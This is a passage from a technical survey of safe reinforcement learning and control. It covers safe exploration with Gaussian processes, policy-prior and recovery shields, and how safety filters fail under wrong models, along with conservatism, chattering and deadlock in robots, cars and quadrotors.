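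A Mars rover that drives down a crater wall it cannot climb back up will explore nothing outside the crater, even if the floor is flat and harmless. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm searches only some of the policies that are guaranteed safe, so it may miss the best one. Among the policies it searches, it favours those that gather new information. In tests that included simulated Martian terrain, it explored better than classical methods.

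### Expanding outward from a safe seed

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tunes a few settings of a system, such as the gains of a controller, without testing unsafe ones. It starts from a set of settings known to be safe. It uses measurements to put a lower bound on the safety of untested settings, adds those whose bound is high enough to the set, and takes its next measurement inside the enlarged set.

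The bounds come from a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model that predicts an unknown function f from nearby measurements. At each point x, it gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). Under suitable assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every x at once

Suppose a rover drives along a line, and f(x) is its margin to tipping over x metres from the start, which must not be negative. Before any measurement, the GP has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere, and the correlation between points r metres apart is exp(−r²/18). The sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and β is 2. The rover measures a margin of 1.0 at the start, and later 0.8 at 1 metre:

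| Position | After the measurement at the start | After the measurement at 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 0.94 ± 0.68, certified | already visited |
| 2 metres | 0.79 ± 1.21, not certified | 0.58 ± 0.47, certified |

The rover may drive to 1 metre after its first measurement, and to 2 metres only after its second. If the second measurement had been 0.7, the lower bound at 2 metres would have been −0.05, and the rover would have had to gather more data before driving there.

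A proof usually needs a larger β. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use a formula that for a single function becomes

β = B + √(ln det(I + K/σₙ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Here B is a limit on the size and roughness of f, K contains the prior covariances between the measured points, and σₙ is the noise level. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, β is 5.3 after the rover's first measurement, and the rover can certify slightly less than half a metre of new ground. The designer has to know B in advance, because the data cannot rule out a sharp drop between two measured points.

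Matteo Turchetta and colleagues extended the scheme to finite, deterministic MDPs in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). The agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. A new state must pass three tests:

- The measurements certify it as safe.
- The agent can reach it from states already certified.
- The agent can get back from it through certified states.

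For the return test, let S be the certified states and S₀ the set to which the agent must return. One step of the calculation gives

S₀ ∪ {s in S : some action leads from s into S₀}

Repeating this step n times finds every state with a certified route back of at most n moves. The crater floor has no such route, even if measurements show that it is flat.

Expansion cannot cross an unsafe gap, so if the best route to the goal starts on a plateau beyond a ravine, the agent never discovers it. Optimality theorems for these methods therefore compare the agent only with policies it could reach through a continuous series of safe ones.

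### Learning the dynamics without resets

When the dynamics are also unknown, the agent cannot reliably steer to where it wants to measure. Prajapat and colleagues handle this by keeping the set of all dynamics models that fit the GP's bounds. The agent may follow a plan only if, under all of these models, the plan respects the constraints and ends in a known safe set. Among such plans, it looks for one that would visit a highly uncertain state under at least one model.

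Such a plan yields information whether or not the prediction is right. If the system follows the predicted path, the agent measures the uncertain state. If the system deviates from that path by more than noise can explain, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the agent has collected data there.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never violates its constraints and exploration ends after a finite number of plans. The proof assumes a known B, smooth dynamics and bounded noise. It also assumes a starting set where a known controller can keep the system under every plausible model, and where the agent can steer from any state to any other. Most earlier methods with comparable guarantees reset the system between episodes, but this method learns from a single continuous run.

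The reward-seeking version, SageDynX, explores only until a pessimistic estimate of the return comes close to an optimistic one. It always keeps a route back to the safe set but doesn't have to take it. In simulated car racing (four state variables) and drone flight (six), its cumulative tracking error was about a tenth that of a method that explored first and pursued reward later. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds.

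The theorem's data requirement is much less practical. For a common type of GP and n state variables, the number of samples grows as (1/ε²)(ln 1/ε)²ⁿ, where ε is the permitted error. The lower bound for any algorithm has the exponent n/2 instead of 2n. For four variables and ε = 0.01, the logarithmic factor is about 200,000 in the theorem and 21 in the lower bound. The theorem's requirement also grows exponentially with the planning horizon when the dynamics amplify small errors.

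### Starting from a cautious policy

A cautious policy is often easier to obtain than a safe set, since an engineer can train one in a simulator or on recorded data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy as the fallback in an algorithm called SOOPER. At step t, the learned policy may take action a only if

cost so far + γᵗQ(s, a) < d

where d is the budget and Q is an upper estimate of the discounted cost of taking a and then following the cautious policy. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 18, the agent may take an action whose second term is 5. If that term is 8, the cautious policy takes over.

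SOOPER computes Q in a learned model and adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. The theorem can require a very large penalty weight, such as 5,940 with γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2, noise of 0.1 and costs of at most 1 per step. An uncertainty of 0.01 at the first step then adds 59 to the estimated cost, more than twice the budget in the example. Under these settings, the learned policy can act only where the model is already very accurate.

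The learned policy trains inside the model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still collect, so it learns to avoid a takeover when it can safely collect more itself. An added reward for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within budget in every episode, and they bound the total regret over learning. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, calibrated uncertainty, and a cautious policy whose expected cost in every state is no higher than that of the best policy within budget.

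SOOPER always stayed within budget in five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy, and in a cart-and-pole task with camera images. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and met the constraint in five repeated runs. The versions used in these experiments estimate uncertainty from disagreement between neural networks, and nobody has proved that those estimates are calibrated.

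*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the uncertainty penalty with sampled models. Its algorithm draws M possible dynamics functions from a GP before learning starts and trims them as data arrive. Each new policy must meet a slightly reduced budget under all of them. If one sample is within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, the policy also meets the full budget in reality. To ensure this with probability 1 − δ for n state variables, the algorithm needs

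M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

where φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. With B = 2, φ(ζ) = 3 and δ = 0.05, two state variables require about 66,000 samples and six require about 32 trillion. Far fewer were enough in the experiments, but runs with fewer samples fall outside the theorem.

The algorithm also requires each policy to visit enough uncertain states, and it stops exploring when no safe policy can do so. On simulated pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks, it stayed within budget in every episode, while a version that checked only the GP's mean prediction did not. Using neural networks and starting from recorded driving data, it improved a policy on a real race car while staying within its cost limit. Its theorem bounds only the expected cost, as SOOPER's does.

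### Recovery with a learned model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) sets a stricter safety requirement, limiting the probability that any state in a run violates a constraint. Its method resembles model predictive shielding with a linear backup policy, but it learns its model from the agent's experience, so each prediction is an ellipsoid of likely states. The shield allows an action if every ellipsoid lies in the allowed set and the last one lies in an invariant set.

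As in the shield for automaton-based rules, the risks ε_t allowed at each step add up to a limit on the risk for the whole run. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, 1,000 steps at 0.01% each give a limit of 10%.

The designer must supply the backup policy and an invariant set valid for the real system, which takes considerable knowledge of the dynamics. Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup policy for Hopper from a linear approximation of the simulator. The theorem also assumes that the GP is calibrated and that predicted states are close to normally distributed.

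The ellipsoids are also too small for the stated probabilities when the state has several variables. Goodall and Belardinelli set their size from the one-dimensional normal distribution, which gives 4.26 standard deviations for ε_t = 0.001%. In two dimensions, an ellipse of that size leaves out about 0.011% of a normal distribution, 11 times the stated 0.001%.

By the end of training, the shielded agents had no violations in any of ten simulated environments, but they did have some early in training, before the Gaussian process was calibrated, which is when safe exploration matters most. On Hopper, the shield intervened at every step, and the robot earned its full reward for not falling but none for moving forward.

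RECREG, which Goodall and Belardinelli designed for rules written as automata, learns the backup policy as well. Its theory covers environments with few enough states to list. If the transition probabilities are known, the guarantee holds from the first step. If the agent estimates them, the guarantee begins only after it has tried every action in every state about

(H/ε′)² S ln(AS/δ)

times, ignoring constants. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps within which danger becomes visible, and ε′ is smaller than the risk allowed per step. With 100 states, four actions, H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 900 million trials of each action in each state, including the dangerous ones.

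A model-free version estimates the risk of each action directly, and its guarantee holds only once learning has converged. In small test environments, both learning versions almost always reached the required safety level by the end of training. For Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli used a neural network as the model. The agent earned more reward than the comparison methods and had few violations, but the guarantee there depends on the network's accuracy.

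### Shielding against every plausible model

In a finite environment, an agent can estimate transition probabilities by counting outcomes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard way to turn counts into ranges that contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. Their robust shield is the budget shield described earlier, except that each check uses the worst-case probabilities within these ranges. If all the true probabilities lie within their ranges, the shield keeps the risk below the threshold both during and after learning.

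Suppose the designer wants 95% confidence in 1,000 ranges at once. Each may then be wrong with probability 0.005%. For an outcome that never occurred in N trials, the upper limit is 1 − 0.000025^(1/N):

| Trials without the outcome | Point estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 65% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 0% | 0.05% |

A shield built on point estimates assigns the outcome zero probability in all four cases. If an action causes a crash 1% of the time, 100 trials have a 37% chance of containing no crash, and the shield will then estimate the action's crash risk as zero.

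Counting observed transitions is not enough to prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer has to state which transitions can occur or give a minimum probability for those that can.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. Where a robust shield existed, it met the threshold in the tests. Returns were low with few samples and approached those of a shield built from exact probabilities as the samples increased. Shields built from point estimates often gave high returns but frequently missed the safety threshold with small and medium samples. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, enough to reveal frequent violations but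 not rare ones.

The samples came from trying every action in every state of a simulator, dangerous ones included, before the shield existed. The guarantee therefore covers the agent while it learns its task, but not the collection of these samples. Without a simulator or suitable records, someone would have to collect them on the real system.

### What each method needs in advance

An agent can start with less prior knowledge if its designer gives up a formal safety guarantee. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) requires only a definition of failure and some initial data. It trains a safety filter inside a learned model to avoid failures and states where the model is uncertain. The filter becomes less restrictive as new data make the model reliable in more states. On a cart-and-pole task and a simulated walking robot, the method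 reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established methods. But safety carries over to the real system only where the model is as accurate as it appears to be.

| Method | Needed in advance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A probability distribution over possible dynamics | The agent can return with a chosen probability |
| Turchetta and colleagues | Safe starting states, known moves and a smooth safety function | Every visited state is safe, with high probability |
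| Prajapat and colleagues | An invariant safe set, smooth dynamics and a noise limit | No violation at any time, with high probability |
| Wendl and colleagues | A cautious policy and smooth dynamics | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability |
| *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | A policy that is safe under all initially plausible dynamics, and smooth dynamics | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability |
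| Goodall and Belardinelli, GP model | A backup policy with its invariant set | Limited risk per run, once the GP is calibrated |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, RECREG with estimated probabilities | A horizon within which danger becomes visible | Limited risk per run, after enough trials of every action |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Samples of every action in every state, and the possible transitions or their minimum probability | Limited risk during and after task learning, with high probability |
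| Eisele and colleagues | A definition of failure and initial data | None |

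## What happens when the model is wrong

A safety proof covers only systems that match its assumptions. Suppose the car's brakes can slow it by only 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5. A filter built on v² ≤ 10x lets the car reach 10 m/s at 10 metres from the wall and then brakes fully. The car now needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at

√(100 − 2 × 4 × 10) ≈ 4.5 m/s

By the time the error shows, the filter is already braking as hard as it can.

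A more cautious filter may prevent a crash despite the same error. The barrier filter with α = 0.5 starts braking at 30 metres and never commands more than about 2.5 m/s², which the weak brakes can deliver. With α = 2, it starts braking at 15 metres and eventually commands more than 4 m/s², and the car hits the wall at about 2.3 m/s. The proof assumes 5 m/s² in both cases, so the first car's safety does not follow from it.

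### Six ways the assumptions fail

Wrong model parameters can cause a crash even when the error is on the cautious side. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-tenth-scale race car using a predictive controller with barrier constraints and a fixed tyre model, measured on rubber tyres. The car left its path and crashed on slippery plastic tyres, and it also crashed on rubber tyres when uneven acceleration made them slip. The paper describes the fixed model as too conservative in both tests.

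**Disturbances beyond the assumed bound.** The same team flew a small quadrotor past an obstacle while a fan pushed it sideways. With a barrier filter that assumed no wind, the quadrotor violated the constraint in six of eight flights. In a hovering test, it hit the obstacle after about eight seconds.

**State-estimation error.** If the car's sensor overstates the distance by one metre, the filter starts braking at 9 metres instead of 10, and a car with perfect brakes hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) tested a tracked robot on a raised platform, estimating its position from a camera and inertial sensors. When its barrier filter made no allowance for estimation error, the robot drove off the edge after 24 seconds and tipped over.

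**Checks only at sampling instants.** Suppose a filter checks the car's current state ten times a second and brakes only when v² ≥ 10x. If the car is just inside the boundary at one check, travelling at about 10 m/s with 10 metres to the wall, the task policy can accelerate at 5 m/s² until the next. The car is then about 8.975 metres from the wall at 10.5 m/s, and it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s even with perfect brakes. This delay of a tenth of a second does about as much damage as losing a fifth of the braking power. Checking the predicted next state, as the discrete-time reachability filter does, removes this error if the prediction is exact and the car cannot fail between checks.

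A shield can be correct for its model and still fail because the model omits a feature of the real system. If the designer of the parcel robot's shield forgets that the middle cell is icy, the shield lets the robot wait until two steps remain before crossing the ice. A robot that waits that long has a 10% chance of getting stuck and missing its deadline. AL-Sunni and colleagues simulated a quadrotor with a hidden payload that added 30% to its mass. They tested three adaptive filters that estimated the outside forces but did not explicitly model how the payload weakened the effect of thrust. With these filters, the quadrotor hit obstacles in 3, 8 and 10 of 26 runs. The filters differed in other ways, so the omission may not explain every collision.

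Daş and colleagues tested a filter whose safety margin depended only on the barrier value. It was safe in simulation, where the estimation error had a fixed bound, but violated the constraint on the real robot, where the uncertainty changed over time.

### The bound that Gaussian-process users guess

Safety proofs for exploration with Gaussian processes (GPs) use safety bounds that are β standard deviations wide. The proofs calculate β from B, an upper limit on the unknown function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is a space of functions defined by the GP's covariance.

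Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of for SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the calculated β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. This substitution invalidates the safety theorem.

They measured the consequences on artificial functions whose norm they knew. For 100 random functions, they drew 10,000 data sets each and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the GP's prediction everywhere. On average it failed to do so for 27% of the data sets, with large differences between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, with a permitted failure probability of 1% where they calculated β:

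| How SafeOpt set β | Runs with an unsafe test |
|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated, with B = 2.5 (too low) | 1,338 |
| Calculated, with the true norm | 0 |

These rates depend on the test problem. The safety threshold was only 0.2 standard deviations below the function's average, so unsafe inputs were probably common. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that constant values of β have worked in published robot experiments. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that such heuristics often invalidate the guarantees but may still produce useful "cautious" behaviour.

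Engineers have no reliable way to find B. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that engineers could use to turn ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. Measurements alone give only a lower limit on the norm. Engineers also can't rely on trial and error, because a trial with the wrong B may be unsafe. A very large B makes the bounds so wide that exploration stops.

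### Replacing the guess

Fiedler and colleagues propose a method called LoSBO, which bases safety on two other quantities: a limit L on how fast the function can change (a Lipschitz constant) and a limit E on the measurement noise. A measurement y at x certifies another point x′ if

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ 0

If the rover's margin changes by at most 0.5 per metre and the noise never exceeds 0.2, a reading of 1.0 guarantees that every point within 1.6 metres is safe. This guarantee is deterministic and does not depend on the GP, which only helps choose the next test. There is no proof that the method will explore well.

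The user still has to know L. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physics or detailed simulations. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L is also unknown and about as hard to estimate as the norm. Their example is a system that multiplies its state by a constant *a* at each step. At *a* = 0.9999, the state shrinks towards zero, and a starting value of 1 falls to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. At *a* = 1.0001, the state grows without limit, and the same starting value reaches about 22,000 after as many steps. A valid L for a controller setting near such a threshold can be very large.

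Their alternative estimates the norm from data. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and uses one of the largest norms among them as B. In tests on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for two. They also used the method to tune a real pendulum on a rotating arm in 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment. With their settings, the theorem gives a safety probability of 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, with 99% confidence. The theorem assumes that the true norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, and they concede that nobody has access to that distribution in practice.

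*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) drops the norm and treats the unknown function as a random draw from a distribution the designer chooses. The method samples many functions that fit the data and uses their lowest and highest values at each point as bounds. It allows for sudden jumps, which GP methods handle badly, and it tuned a real pendulum without a violation. But the guarantee depends on the chosen distribution.

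Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm by fitting functions to finer and finer grids of measurements and extrapolating the growth of their norms to a limit. The theory behind the extrapolation is rigorous for sufficiently smooth functions, but the method needs noise-free measurements at points that are all safe to test. It therefore suits a function an engineer can compute, such as the output of an existing controller, but not a robot whose behavior is still unexplored. They write that no general solution exists so far, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* still assumes that B is known.

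### Planning for the worst case

A robust filter uses the worst model in a stated range, as in the wet-road example from reachability analysis. If the designer assumes the brakes slow the car at 4 m/s², the theorem holds again for any brakes at least that strong. But a car travelling at 10 m/s must then start braking 2.5 metres earlier, even if its brakes are perfect.

The price was much higher in AL-Sunni and colleagues' quadrotor simulation. The quadrotor had to descend through five gates between obstacles, with its hidden payload and a wind that reversed three times. Each filter ran from the same 26 starting positions:

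| Filter | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model (no wind, drag or payload) | 46% | 0% |
| Worst case over wind and drag | 100% | 0% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% |
| L1 adaptive control | 69% | 92% |
| Robust adaptive barrier | 88% | 100% |
| Look-back filter | 100% | 100% |
| True parameters known | 100% | 100% |

With the worst-case filter, the quadrotor avoided every obstacle because it flew out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never returned. The filter's bounds also left out the payload, so its theorem did not cover this quadrotor.

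### Choosing among candidate models

The look-back filter is AL-Sunni and colleagues' own method. It stores a large set of candidate models, 11,341 in the simulation, each with a different combination of wind, drag and payload. At every step, it adds up each model's prediction errors over the last few steps. It keeps every model whose total is within a tolerance η of the lowest and searches for an action that satisfies the barrier condition under all of them. With η = 0 it uses only the best-fitting model, and with a large enough η it becomes a worst-case filter over the whole set.

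They prove that the true system stays safe under these conditions:

- At every step, at least one candidate is no more optimistic about safety than the truth.
- The tolerance is large enough to keep that candidate.
- Some action satisfies all the retained conditions.
- A sudden change in the dynamics does not by itself break one of the intermediate conditions needed when the action affects h only through higher derivatives.

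The controller cannot check the second condition, because it does not know which candidate is the safe one. Al-Sunni and colleagues chose η by experiment and mostly used zero, so the theorem does not certify their results. Their 26 successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence. Raising η from 0 to 0.05 increased the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres.

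Past predictions also cannot reveal a fault that has not yet affected the motion. If a car has never braked, its data fit a model with maximum braking of 4 m/s² as well as one with 5 m/s². Light braking is enough to distinguish the models if the weaker brakes deliver 80% of every command, but if they fall short only near full braking, the filter can detect the fault only by braking hard.

The third condition also matters in practice. Every collision under the three adaptive filters happened after the quadratic program had no solution near an obstacle and the software applied the unfiltered command.

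The look-back filter kept the real quadrotor within the constraint in all eight flights past the obstacle. It also kept the quadrotor safe with a swinging payload and after the experimenters cut the rope in flight. The race car completed six laps on plastic tyres and five on rubber ones.

### Allowing for estimation error

Daş and colleagues tighten the barrier condition to allow for errors in the estimated state:

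dh/dt + αh ≥ γ₁G + γ₂²G²

The filter evaluates everything at the estimated state. G is the length of ∇h·g, so it measures how strongly the action affects h, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of the margin. An estimation error changes the filter's command, so the theorem requires γ₁ to be at least the largest estimation error multiplied by the fastest rate at which the command changes with the state. If γ₁ is smaller, the theorem guarantees only that the system stays in a larger set, which includes some states outside the intended one.

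Large fixed margins make the robot slow down early everywhere. Daş and colleagues instead adjust the margins at every step. Their program samples states around the estimate, calculates how much the command would vary across them, and picks the margins that keep the enlarged set as small as possible. With this filter, the real robot stayed safe and deviated from the reference path for 16.6 seconds, compared with 35.8 seconds with fixed margins.

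The adjustment weakens the proof, because a finite sample can miss the worst state. The robot's error bound also came from a 95% confidence region, so the true error can exceed the bound.

### Correcting a learned filter as it runs

A filter that uses a learned safety value has no exact model whose error an engineer could bound. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust such a filter as it runs. After each step, their method compares the safety value predicted for the chosen action with an updated value based on the next camera image. It records how much the prediction overestimated safety and uses a high quantile of these past errors as an extra margin. If the task policy's next action does not meet this margin, the learned backup policy takes over.

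The method also adjusts which quantile it uses. With a target error rate of 20% and the paper's learning rate of 0.05, each error beyond the margin lowers the working error rate by 4 percentage points, and each step without one raises it by 1 point. A lower working rate means a wider margin. These changes balance when one step in five has an error beyond the margin, so the long-run error rate approaches 20% even if conditions change.

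This theorem is much weaker than a safety proof. It allows errors in a fifth of all steps, and those errors can be consecutive. It applies to the learned value, which may misestimate the real danger, and it does not certify the backup policy.

Huriot and colleagues tested the method on a Safety Gymnasium driving task with camera images, counting the steps per 1,000 in which the learned value signalled danger. A filter with a fixed threshold averaged 140 such steps. The adaptive filter averaged 36 with a target error rate of 20%, and 20 with a target of 10%. The car reached 5.92 goals per run without a filter, 1.16 with the fixed threshold, and 1.20 and 0.80 with the adaptive filter at the 20% and 10% targets. These counts show that the method keeps the learned value higher, but not how many collisions it prevents.

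## Conservatism, liveness and lost performance

In Huriot and colleagues' driving task, every filter cut the number of goals the car reached by about 80% or more. A filter can lower performance because its safe set is smaller than necessary, because it disturbs learning, or because it keeps the system safe but stops it from ever finishing its task.

The choice of safe set alone can greatly affect how long a task takes. Suppose the braking car starts 40 metres from the wall at its top speed of 10 m/s and has to park at the wall. With the largest safe set, v² ≤ 10x, it can cruise for 3 seconds and brake for 2, arriving after 5 seconds. With a barrier based on half-strength braking, v² ≤ 5x, it arrives after 6 seconds. With the linear chain of barrier conditions, which gave v ≤ 0.25x, the car has to slow down from the start. It takes almost 15 seconds to get within a metre of the wall, and in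 theory it never arrives.

### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter, which replaces only actions that could take the system out of the largest safe set, does not lower the performance an agent can eventually reach. The filter and the environment together form a "filtered MDP", in which proposing action a in state s has the effects of φ(s, a), the action the filter lets through.

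The theorem makes three claims:

- The system never leaves the safe set during training, whatever the agent proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
- If a policy is within ε of the optimum in the filtered MDP, then running it through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best policy that never fails.

Safety follows from the definition of the filter. Convergence carries over because a fixed filter makes the filtered MDP just another MDP. For optimality, the best value behind the filter satisfies

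V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

The best value among policies that never fail satisfies the same equation without the filter, with the maximum taken over safe actions only. The filter maps every action to a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged, so as a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The two maxima are therefore equal, and both values satisfy the same equation. Since γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal.

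Suppose three actions have returns of 10, 6 and 4, and the first is unsafe. If the filter replaces the first action with the third, the agent observes returns of 4, 6 and 4 and learns to choose the second, which is the best safe action. If an overcautious filter also replaces the second action with the third, the agent observes 4 every time and gets 2 less than it safely could.

If the filter instead replaces the unsafe action with the second one, the agent observes 6, 6 and 4, and has no incentive to stop proposing the unsafe action. The theorem therefore holds only if the same filter stays on after training. Policies in the CBF-RL and PS2-RL experiments often failed with the filter switched off.

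### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem compares the agent with the best policy that never fails, so the constraint itself can still reduce reward. The theorem also requires the largest safe set, which is rarely available. With a smaller safe set, the same argument shows only that the agent can reach the best performance possible within that set.

The theorem also does not address how fast the agent learns, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work. The convergence results that carry over, such as the one for tabular Q-learning, require the agent to explore enough with the filter in place.

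They tested approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point among four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. The observations have 72 and 40 dimensions, so they used RL to train a fallback policy and a safety value. One filter relied on the learned value. The other, like model predictive shielding, simulated the fallback policy, which had to bring the car almost to a stop within 100 steps.

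Over five random seeds, the filter that simulated the fallback had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than constrained policy optimization (CPO) or ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC), whose episodes ended at the first violation. In the Goal task, both filtered agents matched SAC's return, while CPO needed much longer training to do so. In the Circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned fastest and ended with the highest return.

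These results are encouraging, but they do not test the optimality claim, because the filters were approximate and the best safe return is unknown. The claim also cannot explain the higher return in the Circle task, because SAC could have driven the same way without a filter but had settled on a worse policy. Learning may have been faster in that task because it rewards speed near a wall, where the filter prevents many crashes that would otherwise use up training time. In the Goal task, the shortest path often avoids obstacles anyway.

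The violation counts cover only the task policy's training. The fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the task policy in the Goal task, but one filter can serve many tasks.

### Chattering

A task policy that does not account for its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, causing control to switch rapidly between the policy and the filter, which is known as chattering. Suppose a robot that sets its velocity directly is 5 centimetres from a wall and updates its command ten times a second. The policy always proposes 1 m/s towards the wall, and the filter's backup action is 1 m/s away from it. The proposal would take the robot 5 centimetres past the wall, so the filter backs it up to 15 centimetres. From there the proposal is safe and returns the robot to 5 centimetres, so the cycle repeats and the robot reverses direction at every update.

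A barrier filter with α = 1 would avoid this by limiting the robot's speed towards the wall to 5 centimetres per second at that distance, and to less as it gets closer. The robot would move smoothly, but very slowly, until it stopped.

Training with the filter in the loop discourages chattering if chattering lowers the reward. But if the reward does not penalise wear or jerky motion, a chattering policy can still be optimal. Designers can penalise the filter's corrections, but the agent then maximises a different reward, and the theorem no longer guarantees the best return on the original task.

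### Deadlock at an obstacle

A robot that drives straight towards a goal behind a round obstacle stops at the point where the proposed velocity and the filter's correction cancel. For a robot that sets its velocity directly, this happens at a point on the boundary (h = 0) where

a_task + λ∇h = 0 for some λ ≥ 0

Control theorists call such a point an undesired equilibrium. Whether the robot stays there depends on how it responds to a slight push to one side.

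Suppose the goal is at the origin, and an obstacle with a radius of 1 metre has its centre at x = 3, y = 0. The robot approaches from the far side, and its controller proposes a velocity of −k₁x along the line to the goal and −k₂y across it. The equilibrium is at x = 4, y = 0. If a disturbance moves the robot around the obstacle's edge by a small angle θ, the filtered velocity changes this angle at the rate

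dθ/dt ≈ (4k₁ − k₂)θ

If k₁ = k₂, the angle grows, and the robot slides around the obstacle and reaches the goal. Only a robot exactly on the line stops, and a little noise frees it. If k₂ is more than 4k₁, the controller pulls the robot back to the line, where it stays. With k₂ = 7k₁, every robot that reaches the edge within 60 degrees of the equilibrium gets stuck this way. Without the obstacle, the robot would reach the goal from anywhere with either controller.

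*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to several barriers. Displacements away from the active boundaries always die out, so the system can escape an equilibrium only by moving along them. If the number of independent boundaries meeting at an equilibrium equals the number of state variables, no such direction remains and the equilibrium is stable. In the plane, a robot therefore gets stuck in the notch between two overlapping obstacles if the controller pushes it there.

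*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) uses training to remove stable deadlocks. The method simulates the filtered system from many starting points and penalises distance from the goal. It then adjusts the controller's gains, the barrier's α and the weights that determine which corrections the filter applies. Every update provably keeps the unfiltered controller stable, but training is not proven to remove every stable deadlock.

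In simulations with a single round obstacle, the initial controller had a stable deadlock. After training, all the simulated robots reached the goal, and the only remaining undesired equilibrium appeared to be unstable. This is the best possible result with linear controllers, because some robots pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a continuous control law cannot send robots on the dividing line either way. With five elliptical obstacles in a box, training turned a system with three stable deadlocks into one with only unstable equilibria.

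An RL agent trained with the filter in place can also learn to go around an obstacle, because a stuck robot usually earns less reward. Deadlock is a greater risk when an engineer adds a filter to a finished controller.

### Safe on one measure, unstable on another

A filter can also enforce its constraint while other state variables grow without bound, as Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) show in *When are safety filters safe?* For example, a person balancing a broom has to move their hand in the direction the broom tips. A filter that stops the hand at a wall keeps the hand within its limit but lets the broom fall.

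*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives a test for linear systems with one flat boundary, based on the matrix that governs the motion while the filter is active. If this matrix has a positive real eigenvalue, some deviation grows exponentially and some trajectories are unbounded. If the matrix is invertible, an undesired equilibrium exists exactly when the number of positive real eigenvalues is odd. Any such equilibrium is therefore unstable, so a single flat boundary cannot create an isolated stable deadlock in this setting.

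For systems with only one control input, changing α or the controller's gains cannot alter either result. More generally, Mestres and colleagues use convex optimization to search for gains that return the filtered system to its target state from every starting point. When the search succeeds, the filter causes neither deadlock nor divergence.

### Why a shield cannot enforce liveness alone

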